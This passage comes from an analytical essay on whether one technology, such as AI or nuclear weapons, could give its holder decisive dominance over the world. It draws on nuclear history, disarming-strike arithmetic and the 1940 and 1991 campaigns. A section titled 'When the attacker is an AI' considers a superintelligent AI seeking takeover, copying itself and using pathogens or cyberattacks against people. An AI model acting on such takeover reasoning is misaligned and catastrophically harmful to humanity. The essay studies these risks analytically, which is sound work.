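# What would make one technology decisive on its own against a technologically equipped world

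## What a technology would have to do to win on its own

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder completely dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about what might happen if someone built an AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to the book, summarises his argument that the faster the leading AI project improves, the wider its lead over the runner-up, and that a wide enough lead would let one project "dictate the future". The project could do this by setting up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency for the whole world.

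The idea has since moved from philosophy into defence policy. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call it the "dominance doctrine" and quote several people who hold some version of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2024 that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". A more cautious version comes from Mitre (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation. His testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd and lists "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" as the first problem. His example is a capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that a single strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate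 in kind.

Mitre claims less here than the phrase "wonder weapon" suggests. The strike in his example disables a retaliatory cyberstrike, but the enemy may still have its missiles. Among the consequences he lists are a disrupted military balance "in key theaters" and a faster technological race, which fall well short of world domination. He treats separately the possibility that AI shifts the balance of power by spreading through whole armed forces, and notes that in past military innovation, adopting a technology mattered more than inventing it. A country might well gain a decisive strategic advantage that way, with better factories and many better weapons. The claim that a single technology could be decisive on its own is stronger, because that technology would have to win outright, without an army, economy or allies to finish the job.

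In a dissent printed with Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that new technologies usually spread before a small group can dominate anyone with them. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The stronger claim appeals because a weapon that could disable opponents would seem to remove the need to outproduce them. Whether such a weapon could exist is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who fear that AI could locate and destroy an adversary's submarines, others who think countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

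### Disarming, ruling and killing

"Winning" can mean that the attacker disarms its rivals, rules them, or kills everyone. Writers on the subject often shift between these meanings, but a technology would have to meet a different standard for each.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that to disarm a nuclear-armed state, an AI would have to give its owner either a preemptive strike that destroys the state's nuclear forces or a near-perfect defence. A country that can still destroy a few of the attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) likewise suggests that a decisive advantage may require a swift and very large lead, enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.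 The victory would also have to last, so the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines the advantage as the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop all others from developing stronger technology while the winner continues to develop its own.

Ruling a country takes far fewer deaths than one might expect. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The raid killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the country of nine million surrendered. This is weak evidence about a weapon acting alone, because German ground troops were already in the Netherlands and stayed to run it. Superior force also fails fairly often to produce obedience. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists Vietnam,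 Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still did not get the governments it wanted. So a technology would not have to kill many people to rule, but somebody or something would have to stay and give orders.

Killing everyone is a different and extremely demanding requirement. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so a weapon would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people, including those who had anticipated it and isolated themselves. The Observatory replies that an AI need not do this all at once. Once it ruled, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. That is a fair objection to treating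 extinction as the only danger, but the AI would first have to meet all the requirements for ruling.

A technology can meet one of these three standards without meeting the others. An attack that kills nearly everybody over six weeks may leave submarine crews and missile officers alive for the first five, with strong reason to fire. A disarmed country can go on refusing to cooperate for decades. A technology that meets none of the three could still be terrible. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for the power to cause a global catastrophe, with ten million deaths or more, without taking over.

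The bars also change over time. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Sotala makes the same point about biological weapons, whose danger depends on how good the world's biological defences are at the time.

### Five tests

Speed of deployment is the number of days between the decision to use a technology and the point at which it has settled the outcome. This includes any work that remains after the invention is finished. Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Producing them would still require factories and production processes, and an armed force would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use them. A superintelligence might cut the design time to an afternoon but leave most of the later work still to be done.

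Scalability concerns what share of the important targets the technology can reach and how much each additional target costs. It depends heavily on the materials required. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, while *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a cyberweapon needs only a computer. But a weapon that is cheap to copy may be expensive to deliver, so the cost per target should include both copying and delivery.

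A weapon's resistance to countermeasures depends on how much time passes between its first use and the spread of an effective answer (the countermeasure window), and on how much of its effect survives afterwards. The answer may be much cruder than the weapon. For example, a country does not need an AI to air-gap its nuclear command network (physically disconnect it from outside systems), which is Fearon's response to the suggestion that an AI could break into the network and take it over.

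One can measure stealth by how far the preparations, and then the attack itself, get before someone able to respond understands what is happening. People may see signs of an attack without recognizing it. Operators, for example, may watch equipment fail for a week and blame bad maintenance.

To win on its own, a technology would need completeness, meaning that it leaves no opponent able to retaliate or recover. Without it, a weapon could do well on the usual criteria of speed, scale, resistance and stealth and still lose. Suppose a cyberattack spreads through a rival's military networks in an hour, without warning, and the rival's engineers repair them within a month. Fearon expects damage to command systems to be temporary in this way, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the government, and the cyberweapon would not have won on its own. An assessment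 should therefore measure what opponents could still do the day after the attack and how long they would need to rebuild the rest.

Completeness is a demanding requirement because falling even slightly short counts as failure. If a rival had 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 would be 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a reliability of about 99.95 percent per weapon. It would also have to know that it had reached that figure, which Fearon considers the deeper problem because nobody can rehearse a one-off attack in the real world.

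A technology could pass the test without destroying everything. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, deterrence by threat of retaliation requires leaders who are able and willing to retaliate, weapons that survive the first strike, and a punishment that the attacker wants to avoid. A technology that removed any one of these would pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of missile defence: a state with a truly effective shield could strike first without fear of retribution even if some enemy missiles survived. The shield would also have to stop every other means of delivery, including a bomb in a shipping container.

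### The race against the defenders

Much of this comes down to a race between the attack and the answer to it. Start the clock when the attacker first uses the technology. Let *G* be the time the attack needs to reach its goal, *N* the time until the defenders notice it, *A* the further time they need to devise an answer, and *S* the time they need to spread that answer to wherever it is wanted. The attack wins if

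*G* < *N* + *A* + *S*

The right-hand side is the countermeasure window. Speed and scalability reduce *G*, stealth increases *N*, and resistance to countermeasures increases *A* and *S*. Completeness has no variable of its own because it defines the goal. An attacker that stops after defeating 95 percent of the opposing forces has a smaller *G* but has not won.

Some weapons reach their goal by growing. Infections spread from person to person, and a machine that can build copies of itself multiplies in the same fashion. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, then

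*G* = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting amount)

where the logarithm to base 2 is simply the number of doublings needed. Imagine an attacker with 1,000 self-copying machines that needs a billion of them to overwhelm everyone, with a doubling time of three days. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so *G* is roughly 60 days. Say the defenders notice on day 20, devise an answer in another 14 days and spread it in 21 more. Their window is 55 days and the attack fails, narrowly.

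Small changes to the assumptions let the attacker win. If the machines double every two and a half days, or if the attacker starts with 10,000 of them, the attack succeeds in about 50 days. In the original case, there are only about 100,000 machines on day 20, when the defenders first notice, which is 0.01 percent of the target. By day 55 there are about 330 million. Such growth looks harmless for most of its course, which favours the attacker, but it also means that a response a few doublings earlier faces far fewer machines. Assuming steady doubling also favours the attacker, since materials run short and the easy targets go first.

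The inequality simplifies any real contest. Defenders seldom wait for a complete answer, and partial measures such as quarantines or disconnected networks lengthen *G* while they work on one. *N* can even be negative, if a spy finds the stockpile before anyone uses it. Retaliation is also faster than devising a cure or distributing a patch, because a state with missiles ready to launch only has to notice the attack and give an order. Against that state, the attacker must finish within *N* plus the time it takes to order and carry out a launch, which may be minutes. A weapon that needs 50 days could finish before any laboratory in the world found an answer and still be too slow to prevent retaliation, unless the victims never learned whom to blame.

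### Announced weapons and secret ones

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which keep working after everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which do not. Nuclear weapons are public. Their owner can display them and often get its way without firing, although display also prompts rivals to build their own, as the short American nuclear monopoly showed. A hidden drone swarm or an undisclosed flaw in an enemy's software is covert, because the enemy can eliminate it once they learn of it. The Munk School's summary of *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, an article by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, concludes that cyber operations are better used than threatened, while the opposite holds for nuclear weapons.

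States with secret capabilities regularly face this trade-off. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long) finds that they are more likely to reveal a capability when they can duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Secrecy can also keep a weapon from deterring anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) starts from the example of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet doomsday device fails to deter because nobody has heard of it.

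An attacker trying to conquer the world cannot threaten others into surrendering with a weapon it keeps secret, so it has to use the weapon, and the first use reveals it. Everything must then work the first time, against real targets on which the attacker has never been able to test the weapon. A public weapon avoids that difficulty but gives every rival time to prepare. The best case for the attacker would be a weapon that it can develop in secret and that no one can counter even after its unveiling. That is a lot to require of a single technology, and some who believe in one add that nobody could name it beforehand.

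### When the attacker is an AI

Most of the reasoning above assumes that the attacker is a state, with citizens to lose and leaders who want to survive. A superintelligent AI acting for itself would have no population to protect, and threats against cities might not deter it. It would not fall ill, so it could release a pathogen that any government would be afraid to use. It might also be more willing to take risks. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold people back from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to an artificial system; people, for instance, dislike betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Sotala adds that an AI might attack on poor odds if several AIs are each preparing a takeover, because another may act first while it waits for certainty.

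An AI runs on hardware that needs electricity, replacement chips, and people or robots to maintain the buildings, the cooling and the grid. Rivals could attack these instead of cities, though Rendall and colleagues note that AIs could copy themselves. If there were copies in several countries, the defenders would have to destroy every one. Vermeer's team thought an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity, including the ability to keep running without human support, since it would have to keep hunting survivors after society had collapsed.

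An AI that still relied on human technicians would seriously harm itself by killing them. It would have more reason to rule them, at least until it had machines to do their work. This dependence also affects how useful each weapon would be. A pathogen would leave the servers intact but the power stations without staff. A cyberattack that shuts down the defenders' grid may also shut down the attacker's data centres, unless the AI has already arranged its own power supply, which is hard to hide on that scale.

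## Nuclear weapons, from the American monopoly to the disarming strike

The atomic bomb is the closest thing in history to a technology that could win by itself. Only the United States had it from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, and a single aircraft carrying one bomb could destroy most of a city. Yet the United States did not come to dominate the world, and by the time it had bombs in large numbers, the Soviet Union had some too.

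### Whether the bomb made Japan surrender

An American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on August 6, 1945. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days later and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria early on August 9, a few hours before a second bomb hit Nagasaki. That night Emperor Hirohito sided with the ministers who wanted peace, and on August 15 he announced the surrender.

Historians still disagree about which shock ended the war, because the shocks came so close together. Those who credit the bomb, such as Sadao Asada, note that Hirohito spoke in his broadcast of the enemy's "new and most cruel bomb". They add that the bomb let the army accept defeat without admitting failure on the battlefield. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack. Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would mediate a better peace, and the invasion ended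 that hope, whereas American firebombing had already burned dozens of cities without bringing a surrender. Hirohito's message to his troops on August 17 mentioned the Soviet entry into the war but not the bomb.

Even if Asada is right and the bomb ended the war, Japan is a poor test of a weapon acting alone. Years of conventional fighting had already brought the country close to defeat. It had lost most of its navy and merchant shipping, an invasion fleet was gathering, and it had no way to strike back at American cities.

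### Four years of monopoly

A war against the Soviet Union would have been a much harder test, and the United States had very few bombs for it. The US Department of Energy gives these totals:

| Year | Bombs | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures, from 6 in 1945 to 235 in 1949. For most of the period, the stockpile on either count was far below what the military wanted. Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), and the armed forces lacked the teams to assemble even the few they had. A witness recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in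 1947.

Delivery was another bottleneck. In May 1946, when the new Strategic Air Command took on atomic bombing, only one of its units could do it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. By January 1949 it had more than 120 suitable aircraft and six assembly teams, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked what the planned atomic offensive would achieve. A committee of six officers under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon of the Air Force reported in May 1949. The war plan, Trojan, called for attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that every bomb would reach its target, which was generous because a separate study was still examining whether the bombers could get through.

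Even so, they expected the offensive to cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 percent, and not permanently. It could kill as many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities. The Soviet Union had just lost about ten times that many people in the war against Germany and had not surrendered. The committee thought the attack would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight and would not "per se, bring about capitulation". Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although shortages, especially of fuel, would later weaken them.

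Harmon and colleagues nevertheless wanted the bomb used early, because they thought it was the only means of doing serious damage quickly and would make other forces' work easier and less bloody. They also expected the attack to cause a psychological crisis that armed forces could exploit if they moved promptly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted most of this but called the psychological conclusions "informed opinions", which was fair, since nobody had ever bombed a country in this way. The prediction about the Soviet army is better supported, because it depends on stocks of tanks, ammunition and fuel that the bombs would mostly miss.

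The next war plan, from December 1949, followed the same reasoning. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, its planners expected the Western allies to lose most of continental Europe despite the bombing. The allies would hold Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back, much as they had in 1944 and 1945. Fragmentary evidence suggests that Soviet planners in 1950 imagined the war in almost the same way.

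Some people wanted the United States to strike, or threaten to, before the monopoly ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known example. Perkins (1994) distinguishes the view that the West should simply attack from Russell's conditional view that it should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept world government or international control of atomic energy. Gentile, writing on American air planning between 1945 and 1950, finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread. Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"?* (1988), finds such thinking surprisingly common among American officials well into the 1950s. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly advocated a war for peace, and the government disowned the speech.

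*Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. That may be true, but the moral aversion is difficult to separate from the military reasons. A president with 13 bombs did not have the option that advocates of preventive war imagined. His own planners expected that if he attacked in 1949, he would lose most of Europe before winning the war with armies.

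Threats did not work well either. Stalin responded to the bomb with what he called "tenacity and steadfastness", and at the London conference of foreign ministers in September 1945 his government became more stubborn, because concessions might have invited more pressure. Holloway thinks the bomb made the Soviet government both more cautious and less willing to compromise. The crash programme Stalin had set up two weeks after Hiroshima produced a bomb several years earlier than the CIA thought probable, so American leaders overestimated how much time they had.

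If the CIA had been right, the monopoly would have become much more dangerous. The American stockpile reached 841 weapons in 1952, and in November of that year a single hydrogen bomb test released about 10 megatons, more than the whole stockpile of 1950. With those weapons and no nuclear rival, the United States might have been able to dictate terms. The early bomb resisted countermeasures fairly well, because the main Soviet answer took four years. But the bomb was scarce, using it required a campaign lasting weeks, and everyone knew about it. Most importantly, it failed on completeness, because the Soviet army would have survived the attack and could have taken much of Europe.

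### The secure second strike

A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces can still retaliate after absorbing an attack. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which the economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s was the important change. Fearon illustrates this with North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With nuclear weapons, North Korea is fairly safe from invasion.

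Fearon compares war between great powers before the bomb to wrestling, where the stronger side can throw the weaker, and war between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, and it will often care more about the outcome.

To win outright, any later technology must therefore neutralize the rival's second strike. Controlling every civilian network in the rival country would not be enough if it could still launch its nuclear missiles.

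Partial nuclear superiority seems to give little advantage. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) examine four crises that others cite as proof that the side with the better arsenal gets its way, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. They conclude that the leaders involved found superiority irrelevant or even dangerous, and that a force able to retaliate is enough for deterrence. Their evidence doesn't show what would happen if one side had no working weapons left, because no state in those crises had lost its arsenal.

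### What a disarming strike has to destroy

A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. The most detailed case that AI might make one possible is Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* ("counterforce" means aiming at an enemy's forces instead of its cities). It builds on a 2006 argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that the United States might be able to disarm Russia in a surprise attack.

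Missile silos are the easiest targets to find, since they cannot move and satellites can photograph them. Lieber and Press counted 799 aimpoints in Russia, including silos, airfields and garrisons, and 2,890 warheads to destroy them, as hardened targets need more than one. The difficulty is hitting the silos before their missiles launch. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. That may be long enough for the defender to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive. A missile from a submarine near the coast can reach even inland targets in about ten minutes. In that time the defender would have to detect the attack, inform its leaders, get a decision, transmit the codes and launch. Pimpale thinks many silos would be lost before the order came through.

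Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry one long-range missile each. In peacetime, Russia and China keep theirs in known garrisons. If the defender becomes suspicious and disperses them, the attacker has to track trucks across an enormous country. Radar satellites can already do some of this tracking, and a large enough constellation could watch the roads continuously. The defender could respond within months by building metal mesh tunnels over patrol roads, covering the mesh with opaque fabric, and sending out decoy trucks.

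Submarines are the hardest targets. In the 1980s the United States apparently knew where most Soviet missile submarines were, thanks to underwater microphones, intercepted communications and attack submarines that trailed them. It has probably lost that ability as submarines have become quieter. Pimpale goes through the alternatives and finds no single method that would work:

- Better microphones eventually run into the background noise of the ocean.
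- Magnetic signals fade with the cube of distance, so doubling the range cuts the signal to an eighth. A sensitive Chinese detector announced in 2017 could reportedly find a submarine from 6 kilometres away, which helps only if the searcher already has a rough position.
- Lasers on satellites might detect submarines down to about 200 metres, but they cannot see through clouds or sea ice.
- Satellite radar might pick up wakes on the surface, mainly from submarines that are shallow or moving fast.

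An attacker could try instead to stop launch orders from getting through. Submarines receive orders by very low frequency radio, from large ground stations that are easy to bomb or from aircraft with weaker transmitters that an enemy can jam. Killing the leadership might delay retaliation by another ten minutes or so while authority passes to someone else. But these measures mostly delay retaliation, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the crews restored contact or acted without it. British submarines, for instance, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists. Cables to silos are cheap to bury in large numbers, and Fearon suggests using codes on paper for radio links.

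### The arithmetic of destroying everything

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would have about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, and would leave two intact on average. Submarines are fewer but harder to find. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, its chance of sinking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Its chance of destroying all 200 weapons and all ten submarines is about 8 percent.

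Missile defence improves these odds, so Pimpale considers it essential to the scheme. If each of the 200 weapons is on its own missile and the attacker can intercept 90 percent of the missiles launched in retaliation, the chance that any given weapon survives the strike and gets through falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The chance that none gets through rises from 13 percent to about 82 percent.

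The defence helps less against submarines, because one that escapes might fire 16 missiles, and the chance of intercepting all 16 is 0.9^16, or about 19 percent. The defence therefore only raises the chance of avoiding any hit from the ten submarines from 60 to 66 percent. Existing defences are also far weaker. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at every incoming warhead would stop about 96 percent of them, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads, fewer than one submarine can carry.

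All these calculations assume independence, meaning that success or failure against one target has no effect on the others. A shared flaw would change the results. If all 200 weapons depend on the same faulty component, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of being able to exploit the fault, the chance of disabling all 200 rises from 13 percent to 99 percent, even though the chance of disabling any one weapon is the same as before. If all ten submarines give off the same telltale signal, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of being able to read it, the chance of finding all ten is 95 percent instead of 60 percent.

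Exploiting a flaw shared across the enemy's arsenal is thus a far more promising route to a decisive strike than building a slightly better missile, but it is also riskier. An attacker that misjudges such a flaw faces the entire arsenal, whereas a few weapons usually survive when independent attacks fall short. The attacker's own weapons can also share a flaw. If there is a 10 percent chance that all its missiles have the same guidance error, its chance of success cannot exceed 90 percent, however good everything else is.

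Defenders protect themselves by using different kinds of forces, which is one reason for having missiles on land, missiles at sea and bombers. If an attacker had an 80 percent chance of finding a fatal flaw in each of three separately designed systems, it would have a 51 percent chance of finding one in all three.

### Whether AI could make it work

Pimpale argues that most of the required technology is already known, and that the obstacles are cost and time. AI that did most of the design and engineering could make satellites, underwater drones and interceptors cheap enough for a superpower to build in huge numbers, including about 100,000 interceptors in space. AI is also well suited to combining the signals from many weak sensors, which is largely a software problem. In this scenario, a country with a big enough lead could build a useful system for finding submarines in two to four years.

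Submarine fleets change much more slowly. Pimpale expects a new class to take five to seven years even if AI does nearly all the design work, and current programmes are slower than that. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and was due to finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. They worry that an adversary with AI could find ways to defeat such systems faster than anyone can modify them. They point out that AI can try thousands of unlikely ideas where the answers are easy to check. Their examples include new ways of identifying undersea vehicles.

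Fearon doubts that any of this would make a strike reliable enough to attempt without a rehearsal, since thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended at nearly the same moment. A superintelligent AI could run simulations, but those depend on assumptions about the enemy that it could not check. This seems right about the whole operation, but less so about its parts. A navy can practise finding its own submarines, and it can trail a rival's in peacetime, as the Americans did for years. But it cannot rehearse finding and destroying all of a rival's submarines at once, along with the strike's other targets, while the rival is trying to shoot back.

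Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) makes a stronger claim, which Fearon reports and largely accepts. Sensor fusion means combining readings from many different instruments into one picture of what is where. Geist uses theoretical computer science to argue that the version of this problem in a disarming strike is intractable, so no computer, perhaps not even a quantum one, could solve it in time. Defenders can make it harder by adding decoys, since every ambiguous object multiplies the number of possible pictures the attacker has to consider.

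This may not rule out a strike. Results about intractability usually concern exact answers or the hardest cases of a problem, and an attacker may need only a good guess about one ocean on one day. The defender can use decoys to make its own case a hard one, but a decoy must fool every sensor it faces. A balloon shaped like a warhead is enough in space, while a fake submarine needs the right noise, wake and magnetism. Geist's argument therefore looks stronger against missile defence than against a patient search for a few submarines.

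The defender can also deliver its weapons in other ways. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it fears American missile defence. Fearon adds that a worried state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide weapons on the seabed. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He grants that one can always imagine an AI that defeats these measures too, but thinks the powers required soon approach mind control.

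These options weaken the argument from slow shipbuilding. A country can restore its deterrent without replacing its submarines. It can send more of them to sea, disperse its trucks, keep some bombers in the air or adopt a policy of launching on warning, all much faster than it can build a new fleet. Generous and colleagues likewise favour preparing many different means of retaliation over repairing the existing ones. Several of these measures have the serious drawback of making accidental war more likely, but a country that accepts that risk has not been defeated.

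But the defender has to know that it needs them, so Pimpale's argument relies heavily on secrecy. An attacker might adapt communications satellites to look for submarines, or hide warheads in an apparent orbital data centre. It could then strike in peacetime, when the trucks are in their garrisons and few submarines are at sea. An attacker willing to lose two cities could also tolerate two surviving warheads, which would raise its chance of success against the 200 weapons from 13 to about 68 percent, even without missile defence. The victim's leaders, with their cities intact and only a few missiles left, might prefer to negotiate. That is possible, but the attacker would be risking its own cities on a guess about how those leaders would respond.

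A disarming strike meets the test of speed better than the bomb of 1949, at least once preparations are complete, since it could be over in half an hour. It scales well against silos but badly against weapons that can be hidden. Its stealth is doubtful because the strike would require years of launches and months of coordination between submarines, bombers and missile crews, and one leak could put the defender on alert. It would resist countermeasures poorly if the defender had even a few months' notice. On completeness, the present evidence favours Fearon, in that AI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence of success against a well-prepared nuclear power.

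The most plausible way for that to change is a discovery that exposes every submarine at once. Pimpale suggests detecting neutrinos, particles that every working reactor emits and no shielding can stop. Existing detectors that could do this at a distance are enormous. A quantum effect might make them small enough to be useful, but nobody yet knows whether it is physically possible.

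## Weapon or whole force in France in 1940 and Iraq in 1991

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and an American-led coalition routed the Iraqi army in about the same time in 1991. These were two of the most lopsided victories of the last century, and neither involved nuclear weapons. People often credit Germany's victory to tanks and dive-bombers and the coalition's to guided bombs. If they are right, superior equipment can sometimes decide a war between large, well-armed forces. But if the winners owed more to how they combined their equipment, an inventor with a brilliant weapon and no army would be in a much weaker position.

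### France, 1940

Germany had fewer tanks than France in the 1940 campaign. World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch* counts more than 3,200 French tanks and about 2,400 German ones. German tanks did not have better guns or armour either. According to Weapons and Warfare, about 1,500 of them carried only machine guns or 20 mm cannon, while the vast majority of Allied tanks had at least a 37 mm gun. German armour was at most 30 mm thick, half the thickness of the armour on the French Char B.

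Tank Archives' *Colossus on Clay Feet* (2021) nevertheless blames the defeat on the French tanks, with some justification. The most common, the Renault R35, had a crew of two, as World of Tanks notes, so the commander had to load and fire the gun while watching the battlefield and directing the driver. Many French tanks also lacked radios. But these faults mattered largely because they made it hard for tanks to work together, rather than because they left individual tanks too weak to win a duel.

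The Germans had worked on that problem for years. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* rejects the idea that this advantage was luck, because Heinz Guderian, the general who broke through at Sedan, had ordered radios for German tanks. HistoryNet's review of the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser's book *The Blitzkrieg Legend* reports that the German army had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators as the French. German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days. German commanders also told their subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how, so an officer who found a gap could drive through it without asking. Radios alone would not have fixed the French army. When Maxime Weygand took command, his headquarters had a single telephone, and the switchboard operator went to lunch from noon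 to 2 p.m.

Germany also concentrated its forces. It sent seven of its ten armoured divisions through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French had defended lightly, while another attack further north drew the best Allied troops into Belgium. Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, says the Germans had only a bare superiority in the air, largely because they took the enormous risk of committing their whole air force to the initial assault. Air support mattered most at Sedan, where the Germans crossed the River Meuse. Weapons and Warfare finds few if any other places where air support decided the fighting, and even at Sedan the infantry crossed first. Allied aircraft attacked Guderian's bridge on May 14, but German anti-aircraft guns shot down more than 100, and the bridge stayed up.

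The plan could easily have failed. German columns got stuck in traffic on the forest roads, where they would have been easy targets. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that the Allies could have surrounded the attackers if their generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes. Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013; German original 1995) likewise concludes that the German victory was not inevitable. We can infer little from one case about how often such a gamble would succeed. The victory also did not win Germany the war. Most of the British army escaped by sea, Britain fought on, and within five years Germany had lost to countries with far greater resources.

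### Iraq, 1991

The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for almost six weeks before attacking on the ground on February 24, 1991, and stopped fighting four days later. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. That rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France. Every published forecast of coalition losses had been too high by at least a factor of three.

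The usual explanation for the 1991 victory over Iraq is technology. Speaking as US Secretary of Defense in *Perry on Precision Strike*, Perry (1997) credited the combination of precision weapons, stealth aircraft to deliver them, and reconnaissance systems to find targets. The United States had developed these to offset the Soviet Union's three-to-one advantage in tanks and artillery. He said they let the United States win quickly, with very few casualties, against an Iraqi force of roughly equal size. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) contrasts this "technocrat" view with that of "humanists", who mostly credit better training and skill.

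The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks that neither explanation is enough alone. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard had lost less than a quarter of its tanks. Many of the surviving crews fought back. Two US Marine divisions mostly used tanks from the 1960s, without the heat-detecting sights of the US Army's newer M1A1s, and they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. So the best ground equipment cannot explain the low losses. But earlier armies had also faced badly trained opponents, and none had suffered such low losses.

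His main example is the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On February 26, in a sandstorm, nine American tanks and 12 Bradley armoured vehicles ran into a Republican Guard position. In about 40 minutes they hit 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. Two neighbouring American units joined in, and together they destroyed a brigade while losing one vehicle to Iraqi fire.

The Iraqis had made serious mistakes. Instead of digging their tanks into the ground, they had piled sand around them, which did not stop tank shells and showed the Americans where to aim. Their forward observers gave no warning. Many crews were staying out of their tanks because aircraft kept bombing them. When the first shells exploded, some apparently assumed it was another air raid and ran for the shelters.

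The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had built a detailed computer simulation of the battle, which let Biddle report what happened when they corrected the mistakes or removed some of the American advantages:

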